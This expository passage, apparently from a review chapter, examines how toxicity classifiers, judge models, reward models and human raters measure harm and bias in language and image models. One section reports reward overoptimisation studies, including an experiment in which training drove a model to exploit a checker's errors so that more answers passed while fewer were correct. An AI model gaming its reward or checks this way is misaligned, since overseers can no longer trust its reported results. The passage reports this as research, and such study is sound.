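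Recent papers still use these metrics. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) evaluates its method with Perspective at the 0.5 threshold, and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports both metrics of Gehman and colleagues. In the second paper, the trained models wrote shorter texts and sometimes nothing. An empty continuation counts as a success on both metrics because it cannot be toxic.

Expected maximum toxicity also fails to separate bad outputs from worse ones. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that Detoxify gave a wide range of toxic texts nearly identical scores close to 1. If a model's worst outputs changed from crude swearing to detailed threats, the metric might stay the same.

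### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues tested whether people would notice the drops in toxicity that automated scores showed. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and tried three ways of making it less toxic. The first was to filter the training text. The second was to filter the output. The model wrote up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. They trained a separate classifier for this filter so that Perspective would not both select and grade the output. The third was PPLM, an existing steering method that uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.

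| Version of the model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filtered | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations for each version. At least three of 49 raters judged each one, following Perspective's labelling instructions with small changes. The raters saw the prompt and said whether the continuation added to its toxicity. The researchers discarded "not sure" answers and took the share of the remaining answers that were "toxic" or "very toxic". High scores had become rare, so the researchers included more high-scoring texts than a random sample would and gave them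 less weight in the averages. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Human raters also found the treated models less toxic, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from their scores, and the gap grew as the treatment became stronger. For the most strongly treated models, most of the texts that Perspective marked as probably toxic were false positives.

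The treatment can cause this because it removes the texts that classifiers recognise most easily and leaves those on which they disagree or fail. The invented figures below show 10,000 continuations before and after filtering with a second classifier.

| What people think of the text, and its Perspective score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, high score | 400 | 20 |
| Harmless, high score | 100 | 50 |
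| Toxic, low score | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless, low score | 9,400 | 9,840 |

Both classifiers detect open abuse, so the filter removes nearly all of the 400 toxic texts with high scores. It removes only half of the 100 harmless texts with high scores, because the second classifier does not make all of the same errors as Perspective. Most veiled insults remain because neither classifier detects them. Filtering reduces the toxic share of high-scoring texts from 80 per cent (400 of 500) to 29 per cent (20 of 70). Even removing toxic text without a classifier would raise the share of false positives among high-scoring texts, because Perspective would still misjudge harmless texts while toxic ones became rarer.

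In this example, the number of high-scoring texts falls by a factor of seven, but the number of toxic texts falls from 500 to 110, a factor of less than five, so the score overstates the improvement. If the classifiers missed no veiled insults, the score would understate it. A developer who keeps training until no texts score high will remove 50 harmless texts and 20 toxic ones, but leave the 90 veiled insults.

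The false positives that Welbl and colleagues found followed a pattern. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) changed selected parameters of Qwen2-7B to make its answers safer. In English, a safety classifier counted 84 unsafe answers before the change and 7 after it, while two human annotators counted 88 before and 3 after. The classifier agreed with the annotators on 96 per cent of answers both times, which the paper takes as evidence that the evaluation is reliable. Yet the annotators judged at least four of the seven answers that the classifier still flagged to be safe. Overall agreement stayed high because nearly all the answers were now easy to classify.

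### What the model loses

Toxicity metrics do not show whether a model has become worse at writing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's loss on existing documents, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the actual words. The strictest toxicity filter on the training data raised the loss to roughly that of a model a third of the size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent.

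Filtering the training text harmed predictions about some groups more than others. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but filtering made it worse at predicting those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and their loss increased the most. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for their comparison variety.

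Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem in GPT-2 with four detoxification methods. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so higher values mean worse prediction. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also varied the strength of GeDi, which steers the model using a second, smaller one. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong steering.

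The figure of 400 probably exaggerates what a user would notice, because a few words with probabilities near zero can dominate perplexity. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare each treated model's continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. The treated models' output was less toxic, but when the prompt was in African American English, it was also less fluent, less relevant and further from the prompt's style. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations more relevant than GPT-2's half as often for those prompts as for the others.

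Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the biased labels behind all four methods. The labels associate African American English and identity terms with toxicity, so a method that steers a model away from toxicity also steers it away from both. The researchers warn that speakers of African American English may have to switch to another variety of English to be understood.

These results date from 2021 and come from models that could only continue a text. Chatbots are now far more capable, and developers train them with many signals besides toxicity. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini 100 excerpts from real conversations and asked for the next turn. The models used fewer features of African American English than the human speakers did, and their replies varied less. Gemini with reasoning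 switched on used the fewest features. The cause may be toxicity filtering, a shortage of such conversations in the training text, or a deliberate choice not to imitate a user's dialect, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) collected strategies for filtering training data, drawn from 55 technical reports on language models, and tested their effects. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination scarcer in the data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that people would have kept 88.5 per cent of the content flagged by training filters and 91.3 per cent of the content flagged by guardrails, which screen a finished model's inputs or outputs. Both kinds of system flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often.

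*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) complicates the case against filtering. It trained small language models on a collection in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences lowered the models' measured bias considerably and their performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but reduced bias less, so having less text does not fully explain the reduction in bias. Filtering can therefore make a model less prejudiced about a group, even if it makes the model worse at writing about that group or in its dialect.

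*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models gave simpler answers to questions in African American English than to the same questions in standard English. On the dialect questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards gave answers that scored 11 per cent higher on reading ease than the ordinary version's answers. The paper concludes that removing safeguards makes the disparity worse. That follows only if the answers to the standard English questions did not become simpler by as much. Even so, the result is evidence against blaming safety training for every difference between dialects.

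Filtering toxic text out of the training data may also be unnecessary if developers steer the model away from toxicity after training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added text from the forum 4chan to clean training data. Adding more of this text made the model more toxic before steering but less toxic afterward. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to steer the model away from it.

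### The same classifier at both ends

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a classifier's errors become hard to detect when the same classifier both shapes a model and grades it. Toxicity is then defined in practice as whatever that classifier scores above its threshold. Suppose Perspective gives high scores to harmless text in African American English. A filter based on Perspective removes much of that text, so the model rarely produces text like it. When Perspective then grades the model's output, few passages score high, and the loss of the dialect counts as a success.

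Toxicity scores can miss two separate problems in a model trained against them. First, if Perspective misses veiled hatred in the training text, it will also miss it in the output. A better classifier or a panel of raters could reveal this error. Second, toxicity metrics measure only what the model writes, so they don't detect when it can no longer write about a subject. A different classifier would not solve this, because even a perfect one would give a perfect score to a model that never mentioned gay people. Detecting this loss requires a test of coverage, such as those by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues.

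Coverage tests that measure loss can also fail to detect that a filter removes a whole topic. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering a model's output can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) / n, where ε is the smallest share of outputs that the filter accepts for any prompt and n is the length of the text in tokens. If the filter always accepts at least a quarter of outputs, the loss per token on a 100-token text can rise by no more than 0.014. A filter could therefore reject every text about women and leave the loss almost unchanged, as long as it accepted at least a quarter of the outputs for every prompt.

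Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the loop amplifies errors. They also overstate the circularity of one example, DExperts, which they list among the methods trained on labels generated by Perspective. Liu and colleagues actually trained the two steering models in DExperts on comments labelled by people. The evaluation is still not fully independent, because those labels came from a dataset released by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, the classifier used to score the results.

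### Order and amount

People prefer the output of models trained against toxicity scores, which they would not do if training had merely taught the models to exploit Perspective. Liu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 960 pairs of continuations from 120 prompts. In every comparison, the crowdworkers rated DExperts less toxic more often than the other method. Compared with untreated GPT-2, DExperts was rated less toxic 10 percentage points more often than it was rated more toxic, and the two were equally fluent. The difference was much larger on Perspective, where toxicity probability fell from 52.0 to 12.8 per cent. The two results are compatible because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the crowdworkers mostly compared ordinary ones, few of which were toxic from either model.

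Rankings of methods have also stayed mostly the same when the classifier changed. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) scored their steering methods with both Perspective and an openly available toxicity model and got the same relative results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored older detoxification methods with a later version of Perspective, most kept their relative positions, but UDDIA and DAPT did not.

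This evidence supports using toxicity scores to rank methods when the differences are large, but not to measure how much toxicity remains. A classifier can rank two methods correctly if it makes similar mistakes on both, but to measure the remaining toxicity it has to be right about the few outputs that still score high and the many that score low. Troshin and colleagues warn that a very low score does not mean a text is safe.

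A classifier can even rank groups of texts in the wrong order when they differ in ways that affect its scores. Welbl and colleagues prompted their standard model with tweets. Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 0.72 for prompts in African American English and 0.59 for prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each variety, and their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 and 0.10. After the training text was filtered, Perspective's scores were still higher for African American English, at 0.22 against 0.14, while the raters' averages were 0.02 and 0.04, too close to tell apart with so few texts. Perspective correctly showed that filtering reduced toxicity for both varieties, but the human ratings did not show the difference it reported between them.

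The lowest published scores are the hardest to interpret. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, ordinary reinforcement learning with a toxicity reward reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability from 52.0 to 4.4 per cent, and the paper's own method reduced it to 0.7 per cent. The rival methods' figures came from earlier papers, which may have used other versions of Perspective. People judged the paper's summarisation results but not its detoxification results, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 4.4 and 0.7 per cent a reader would notice.

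### Optimising an imperfect reward

Toxicity scores are one case of a general problem with learned rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this problem with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large reward model supplied the "true" rewards instead of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked both rewards. The small model's reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.

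In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The true reward follows this formula:

R = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original model's. The constants a and b are fitted to the data. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting value at d = 5. The true reward follows a similar curve under reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true reward that optimisation could reach.

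Part of the shortfall arises because selecting the highest scores also selects answers whose scores are inflated by error. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, then on average only half of any gain in the score is real. This effect alone would slow the rise in true quality but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline requires another cause, such as errors that become larger or more frequent in unusual answers.

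*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log(M) and K, where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log(M), so the limit set by the data rises by only about 41 per cent. Allowing more divergence than the data can support does not increase the gain and risks over-optimisation.

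In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker with known errors rewarded a model's answers. Training raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. More than half of the model's answers already exploited the checker's errors before this training, so reinforcement learning had many such answers to reinforce.

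None of these experiments concerns toxicity, and the human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected show no comparable reversal. Toxicity may be a safer target in one respect, since a model can lower its score without fooling the classifier, by writing bland text. The model is then more likely to lose topics, dialects and detail than to become more abusive. Checking for a reversal would also take little work at the scores that recent methods reach. A toxicity probability of 0.7 per cent on 10,000 prompts leaves about 70 prompts with a high-scoring continuation. People could read all of those continuations, along with a random sample of low-scoring ones to look for abuse that Perspective missed.

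## Language models and reward models as raters

A judge model is a general language or vision-language model prompted to rate or label another model's outputs. Perspective's training labels determined what it scored as toxic, and its users could change only the threshold. A judge model's prompt can contain a written definition, which anyone can inspect and a developer can edit without any retraining. Judge models have spread quickly in safety testing. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 popular tests of bias and safety in language models. Only three of the 17 tests from before 2024 use a judge model, but all six from 2024 and 2025 do.

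### A definition in the prompt

In one prompt from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), a comment counts as toxic only if it fits one of six categories: general abuse, severe abuse, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. The prompt defines obscenity as "profanity or sexual vulgarity". A model that applied this definition literally would label "I saw his ass yesterday" toxic, which Perspective scored at 0.95. Researchers had to run experiments to find this fault in Perspective, whereas a reader can find it in the prompt's definition. A developer can then add that swearing counts only when it targets someone.

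A judge model's ratings reflect the notion of toxicity it learned from its training data as well as the written definition it is given. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judges' ratings with people's. The judges' average agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.910 with minimal instructions and 0.941 with detailed rules and examples, so the judges needed little of the detail to reproduce people's ratings. A developer could test how far a definition controls a judge by supplying a deliberately narrow one, such as "only threats are toxic", and counting the insults that the judge still flags.

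Guard models are language models fine-tuned to check text against a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of prohibited categories and a conversation, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the text violates. Google's ShieldGemma scores a text by the probability of answering "Yes" relative to "No" when asked whether the text violates a given policy. Users can rewrite the policy, but the fine-tuning labels followed the developer's categories, so a rewritten policy may have less effect than it appears to. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested models including Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned for judging, and concluded that most specialised models are too limited to serve as general judges.

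Vision-language models, like those Onoda and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues used to label race, offer similar freedom with faces. A developer could ask one how a typical Brazilian viewer would describe a face using the Brazilian census categories, whereas FairFace would need new labels and retraining. But the answers are not guaranteed to match those of Brazilian viewers, and a developer can easily name a construct in a prompt without checking that the model can measure it.

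### Judges compared with older classifiers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran the most recent comparison of toxicity judges with people. They had Grok 4.1 write sentences of varying toxicity, and 15 people rated each one from 1 to 7. They then combined ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, which gave 120 judge designs. Each design rated 521 sentences.

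A judge design's average rating differed from the human average by 0.16 points. Perspective's scores were 0.82 points too low, and Detoxify's were 1.03 points too low. Even with minimal prompts, the judges were off by only 0.21 points, so their advantage did not depend on seeing examples that people had rated.

These figures exaggerate the classifiers' disadvantage. The researchers stretched the classifiers' 0-to-1 scores onto the 1-to-7 scale, so a score of 0.5 became a 4, but Perspective's scores do not measure severity. A fitted conversion could eliminate the average error, so comparing how well each instrument orders the sentences would be fairer. The sentences also came from a language model, and judges may do worse on real comments with slang, quotation and missing context.

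Even when the average error is small, errors on individual sentences can be larger. For 83 per cent of the toxicity designs, the typical error per sentence was more than half a point. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they used 0 to mean "neutral", which converts to 4, or moderately toxic, on the 1-to-7 scale. Longer prompts that explained each value reduced this error.

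The choice of model had the largest effect. In a separate task, the same ten models checked whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. They were 96.5 per cent accurate on average, but the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer, rather than rejecting a correct one, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. Two equally accurate toxicity judges could likewise report different shares of toxic text if one mostly missed abuse and the other mostly flagged harmless text.

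In a 2026 analysis of text-generation research, Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 8 per cent of the studies that used a judge model explicitly validated it against human judgement (cited in Vaugrante and Hagendorff).

### When the task changes

A measure that works for one task can fail on another. Gugg and colleagues took four safety tests, most of them scored by fixed classifiers, and asked five older language models to summarise each input instead of responding to it. On two of the tests, DoNotAnswer and the hateful part of ToxiGen, far more outputs were scored as harmful. For every 100 outputs whose score changed from harmless to harmful, at most 18 changed the other way.

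Some of this increase may come from the scoring. The version of DoNotAnswer in this study counts refusals, and a neutral summary such as "the user asks how to make a weapon" is not a refusal. A summary of a hateful post may also have to mention its content. A classifier that scores only the output cannot distinguish reporting abuse from endorsing it, but a judge model that also received the task and the input could, if its policy covered the distinction.

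Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the inputs to fit subjects such as finance and chemical engineering. Perspective then flagged fewer outputs, and they concluded that technical vocabulary causes the classifier to miss toxicity. But the language models may have written less abuse in response to the rewritten prompts. Claude 3 Haiku rated how well the rewriting had preserved the toxic prompts, and its average ratings were between 4.02 and 4.30 out of 5. Those ratings concern the inputs, so they cannot show whether Perspective was wrong about the outputs.

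### Choosing a judge when two answers are reasonable

Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this method can select the wrong judge when raters must give a single answer to a question with several reasonable answers.

Suppose people rate 100 comments, of which 20 are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably be called either. When people must choose one answer, they give the ambiguous comments the benefit of the doubt and answer "not toxic". Judge A gives the same answer for those comments, but because it doesn't detect the toxic reading. It also misses five of the clearly toxic comments. Judge B detects both readings of every ambiguous comment but answers "toxic" when it must choose. A platform wants to hide every comment that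 could reasonably be called toxic, so it lets the judges select every answer that applies.

| Out of 100 comments | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people's single answers | 95 | 80 |
| Makes the decision that people's full answers imply | 75 | 100 |

A developer who compared single answers would choose Judge A, which would leave visible 25 comments that the platform wanted to hide. Judge B would also be better for a platform that hid only clearly toxic comments.

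Collecting more single answers does not solve the problem. If 35 per cent of raters answer "toxic", it could be that 35 per cent see only the toxic reading and the rest see only the harmless one. It could also be that 5 per cent see only the toxic reading, 35 per cent see only the harmless one, and 60 per cent see both and split evenly between the two answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters answer, researchers can recover the underlying views from single answers only if raters are told what to do when several answers fit. For toxicity, adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, would meet this condition.

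The published study used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected by single answers performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected by the proposed method. In the toxicity results from an earlier version with eight judges, Mistral Small was the best at deciding whether to suppress an output, but ranked seventh when the researchers compared single answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on single answers, but its decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's.

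These results depend on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only single human answers, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled which other answers people would have found reasonable. They varied the chance that someone who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", over the range they had measured in the judges. The experiment therefore shows how badly the usual method can fail if people resemble the judges in this respect, but not how often it fails in practice. Checking this for a particular task may need only a small set of extra ratings. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings, which recorded both a single answer and every answer the rater found reasonable, worked almost as well as collecting every reasonable answer for all items.

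The same problem affects face labels. If Jiang and colleagues had let GPT-5.5 label a headshot both "White" and "Hispanic", they could have seen how much of the measured balance depended on faces that fit both labels.

### Ten labels and a different conclusion

A judge that labels nearly every text correctly can still change a study's conclusion. Suppose a researcher compares 500 outputs from each of two chatbots. One judge labels 60 of the first chatbot's outputs and 40 of the second's as hateful, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.035). Another judge labels 55 and 45 as hateful, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.29). The two judges may disagree about only ten of the 1,000 outputs.

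Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, three of them on hate speech, with 18 language models and several prompts per task. They used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They then compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

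The largest models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 per cent of cases and the smallest in about half. The measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so a researcher who always reported "no difference" would also be wrong half the time. Missed differences were more common than false ones. The error rate was highest, at nearly 70 per cent, when the result was close to the significance threshold. Some of those errors are less serious, because a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has hardly changed.

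By deliberately choosing among the tested models and prompts, someone could produce a false difference for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reverse the direction of 68.3 per cent of the real differences. Researchers can guard against this by publishing their choice of model and prompt before labelling the data, and by reporting every combination they tried.

The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are much weaker than current judges, so error rates are probably lower now. But labelling accuracy accounted for only 8 per cent of the explained variation in risk, and prompt wording for less than 1 per cent. Effects can also still fall near the threshold with better models. When the measured difference between two generators is small, a developer should repeat the comparison with another judge before reporting which generator is safer.

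Analyses of 100 human labels alone found false differences about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. However, a sample of 100 misses many real differences. Statistical corrections such as the one by Egami and colleagues reduced false differences to the intended rate, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

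### Reward models for text

Reward models trained on general preferences can reflect social judgements without any explicit definition of them to inspect. If the annotators who compare answers favour one dialect, the model can learn to score that dialect higher, even though nobody labelled the answers for dialect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used software to convert the texts into African American English by changing grammar and spelling. After the conversion, the models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly scored a refusal higher for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but, for "What my partner iPhone PIN?", gave the higher score to an answer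 that revealed the number.

All 17 models also scored the original answers higher than the converted ones, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large gap. But the conversion may have made the answers awkward as well as changing their dialect. Speakers had judged the individual grammar rules acceptable, but texts with the altered spelling scored only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier evaluation. A reward model that penalised awkward writing of any kind would produce the same result.

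A comparison of texts written by people supports this doubt. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 tweets and other texts in African American English, each paired with a mainstream English version written by a person. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no significant difference. This test was less like the normal use of reward models, because the texts were not answers to prompts. Together, the experiments give good evidence that reward models handle the converted texts less accurately, but not that they generally penalise the dialect.

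Even when the prompt had been converted into African American English, every model favoured an answer in mainstream English. Training on such scores would push a chatbot away from the dialect, which could help explain De Timmerman's results. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

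### Reward models for images

Image generators have similar reward models, which score how attractive a picture is or how well it matches its prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of optimising pictures for these scores. They left the generator's parameters unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the random noise it starts from, so that the finished picture scored higher.

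Optimising for PickScore, which was trained on users' choices between pictures, made the pictures more sexual. The share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. A separate measure, the proportion of visible skin, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a mobile phone, and included no request for sexual content.

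To examine race, the researchers then searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and optimised the picture for each reward model. After optimisation for ImageReward, 76.1 per cent of the pictures that had not shown White people were classified as White, compared with 89.2 per cent for HPS and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. Pictures that had started as White almost always stayed White.

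The reward seems to cause much of the racial change in these pictures, rather than a drift towards whatever the generator draws by default. When the researchers optimised the pictures to lower the score instead of raising it, the people in them mostly kept their original race.

The race labels are a weaker part of the experiment. The researchers used CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so optimising for it could change how CLIP represents a picture more than it changes what people see. ImageReward is based on a different model, BLIP, which makes its result more convincing. A panel of viewers could resolve the question by labelling pictures from before and after optimisation.

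In a further experiment that avoids CLIP's labels, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of matched images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to score images higher when the person's gender matched the majority in that job in the United States. A developer who balanced a generator's output and then used such a score to pick the best of several pictures could undo the balancing without noticing.

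### When several judges agree

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 73 per cent of items, and 99.9 per cent of those unanimous answers are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every item, and 10 per cent of their unanimous answers are wrong. When the judges' accuracy is known, agreement well above the level expected from independent errors therefore suggests that they share mistakes.

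Averaging has the same limit. If the judges' errors have equal variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three judges reduces the typical error by 14 per cent, and adding more judges can't reduce it by more than 23 per cent in total. Some of the error is evidently independent in practice. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, varied models matched human judgement better than a single judge did.

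Agreement among reward models can be misleading. All 17 text models favoured mainstream English over the converted texts, but they disagreed on the texts written by people. Four of the 17 started from Llama 3 and at least three from Mistral 7B, so they are not 17 independent raters. HPS and ImageReward gave similar racial rankings, and both learned from images generated from DiffusionDB prompts. The shared data may have caused the similar rankings, but the two models' annotators may also have had similar tastes.

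The design of some procedures makes agreement less informative. Another prompt in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes an existing "safe" or "unsafe" label, with a warning that it may be wrong. A judge that has seen a classifier's answer cannot confirm it independently. In the question-answering task by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the judges' majority verdict became the reference label whenever at least 90 per cent of the 60 judge designs agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 items. An error shared by all the judges would therefore have counted as correct. The risk was small there because the judges could compare each answer with a verified one, but no verified answers exist for toxicity.

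Developers can measure shared errors on items that people have labelled. If two judges are each wrong on 10 per cent of items, independent errors would coincide on 1 per cent. If the errors coincide on 6 per cent, a third judge of the same kind will add little. The overlap may come from shared training data, ambiguous items or wrong human labels. Swapping identity terms, as Garg and colleagues did, helps separate these causes. If the same swap in a harmless sentence raises every judge's score, the judges share a bias.

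Unanimous verdicts need checking too, although developers often ask people to review only the items on which model judges disagree. If 5 per cent of unanimous verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 100 of them would have a 99.4 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

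## Evaluation with human raters, and without assigned categories

Human ratings used to check a classifier need the same scrutiny as the classifier. The wording of the question determines what the ratings measure, and raters make errors when they tire, hurry or misread an instruction. But when two raters disagree about a contested category such as toxicity, neither is necessarily wrong. Researchers have to decide who rates, what question they answer, how many people judge each item and how to record disagreements.

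### Who rates

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords that referred to no social group. The raters also answered questionnaires about their politics and beliefs, including an established scale of racist beliefs. The table shows how some of these characteristics were associated with ratings of offensiveness. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

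| Posts | Characteristic of the rater | Association with offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced against Black people | Stronger racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
| Prejudiced against Black people | Conservative rather than liberal | r = −0.37 |
| Prejudiced against Black people | Black rather than White | d = 0.30 |
| In African American English | Black rather than White | No significant difference |
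| With swearwords | Stronger traditional values | r = 0.25 |

For the prejudiced posts, racist beliefs account for about 26 per cent of the variation in ratings (the squared correlation), while race accounts for only about 1 per cent in this sample. White raters averaged 3.59 out of 5 and Black raters 3.85. Two panels with the same racial mix could therefore give quite different ratings if their members held different beliefs.

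The result for African American English held in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained both dialect and swearing. Conservative raters found the dialect posts more offensive and more racist, but the rater's own race made no clear difference. Recruiting Black raters may therefore not be enough to correct dialect bias.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared groups on a larger scale. A recruitment company formed three pools of Americans: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, for a total of 382,500 ratings. The researchers had chosen two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

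The overall differences were small. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ statistically significantly from those of the African American pool. The differences were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

The pools sometimes disagreed sharply about individual comments, and either pool could be the one that found a comment toxic. One comment said that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American raters marked it as toxic, but no control rater did. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ rater, marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic.

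On about 12 per cent of comments, the mean ratings of the control pool and each of the other pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Chance explains part of this. If a comment split every pool evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", two groups of five raters from the same pool would differ by that much 11 per cent of the time. Comments with large gaps mentioned an identity more often than comments with none (71 per cent compared with about 50 per cent), but raters within every pool may simply disagree more about comments that mention an identity.

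Goyal and colleagues also trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well each classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. HateCheck is a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors.

| Test set | Control ratings | LGBTQ ratings | African American ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

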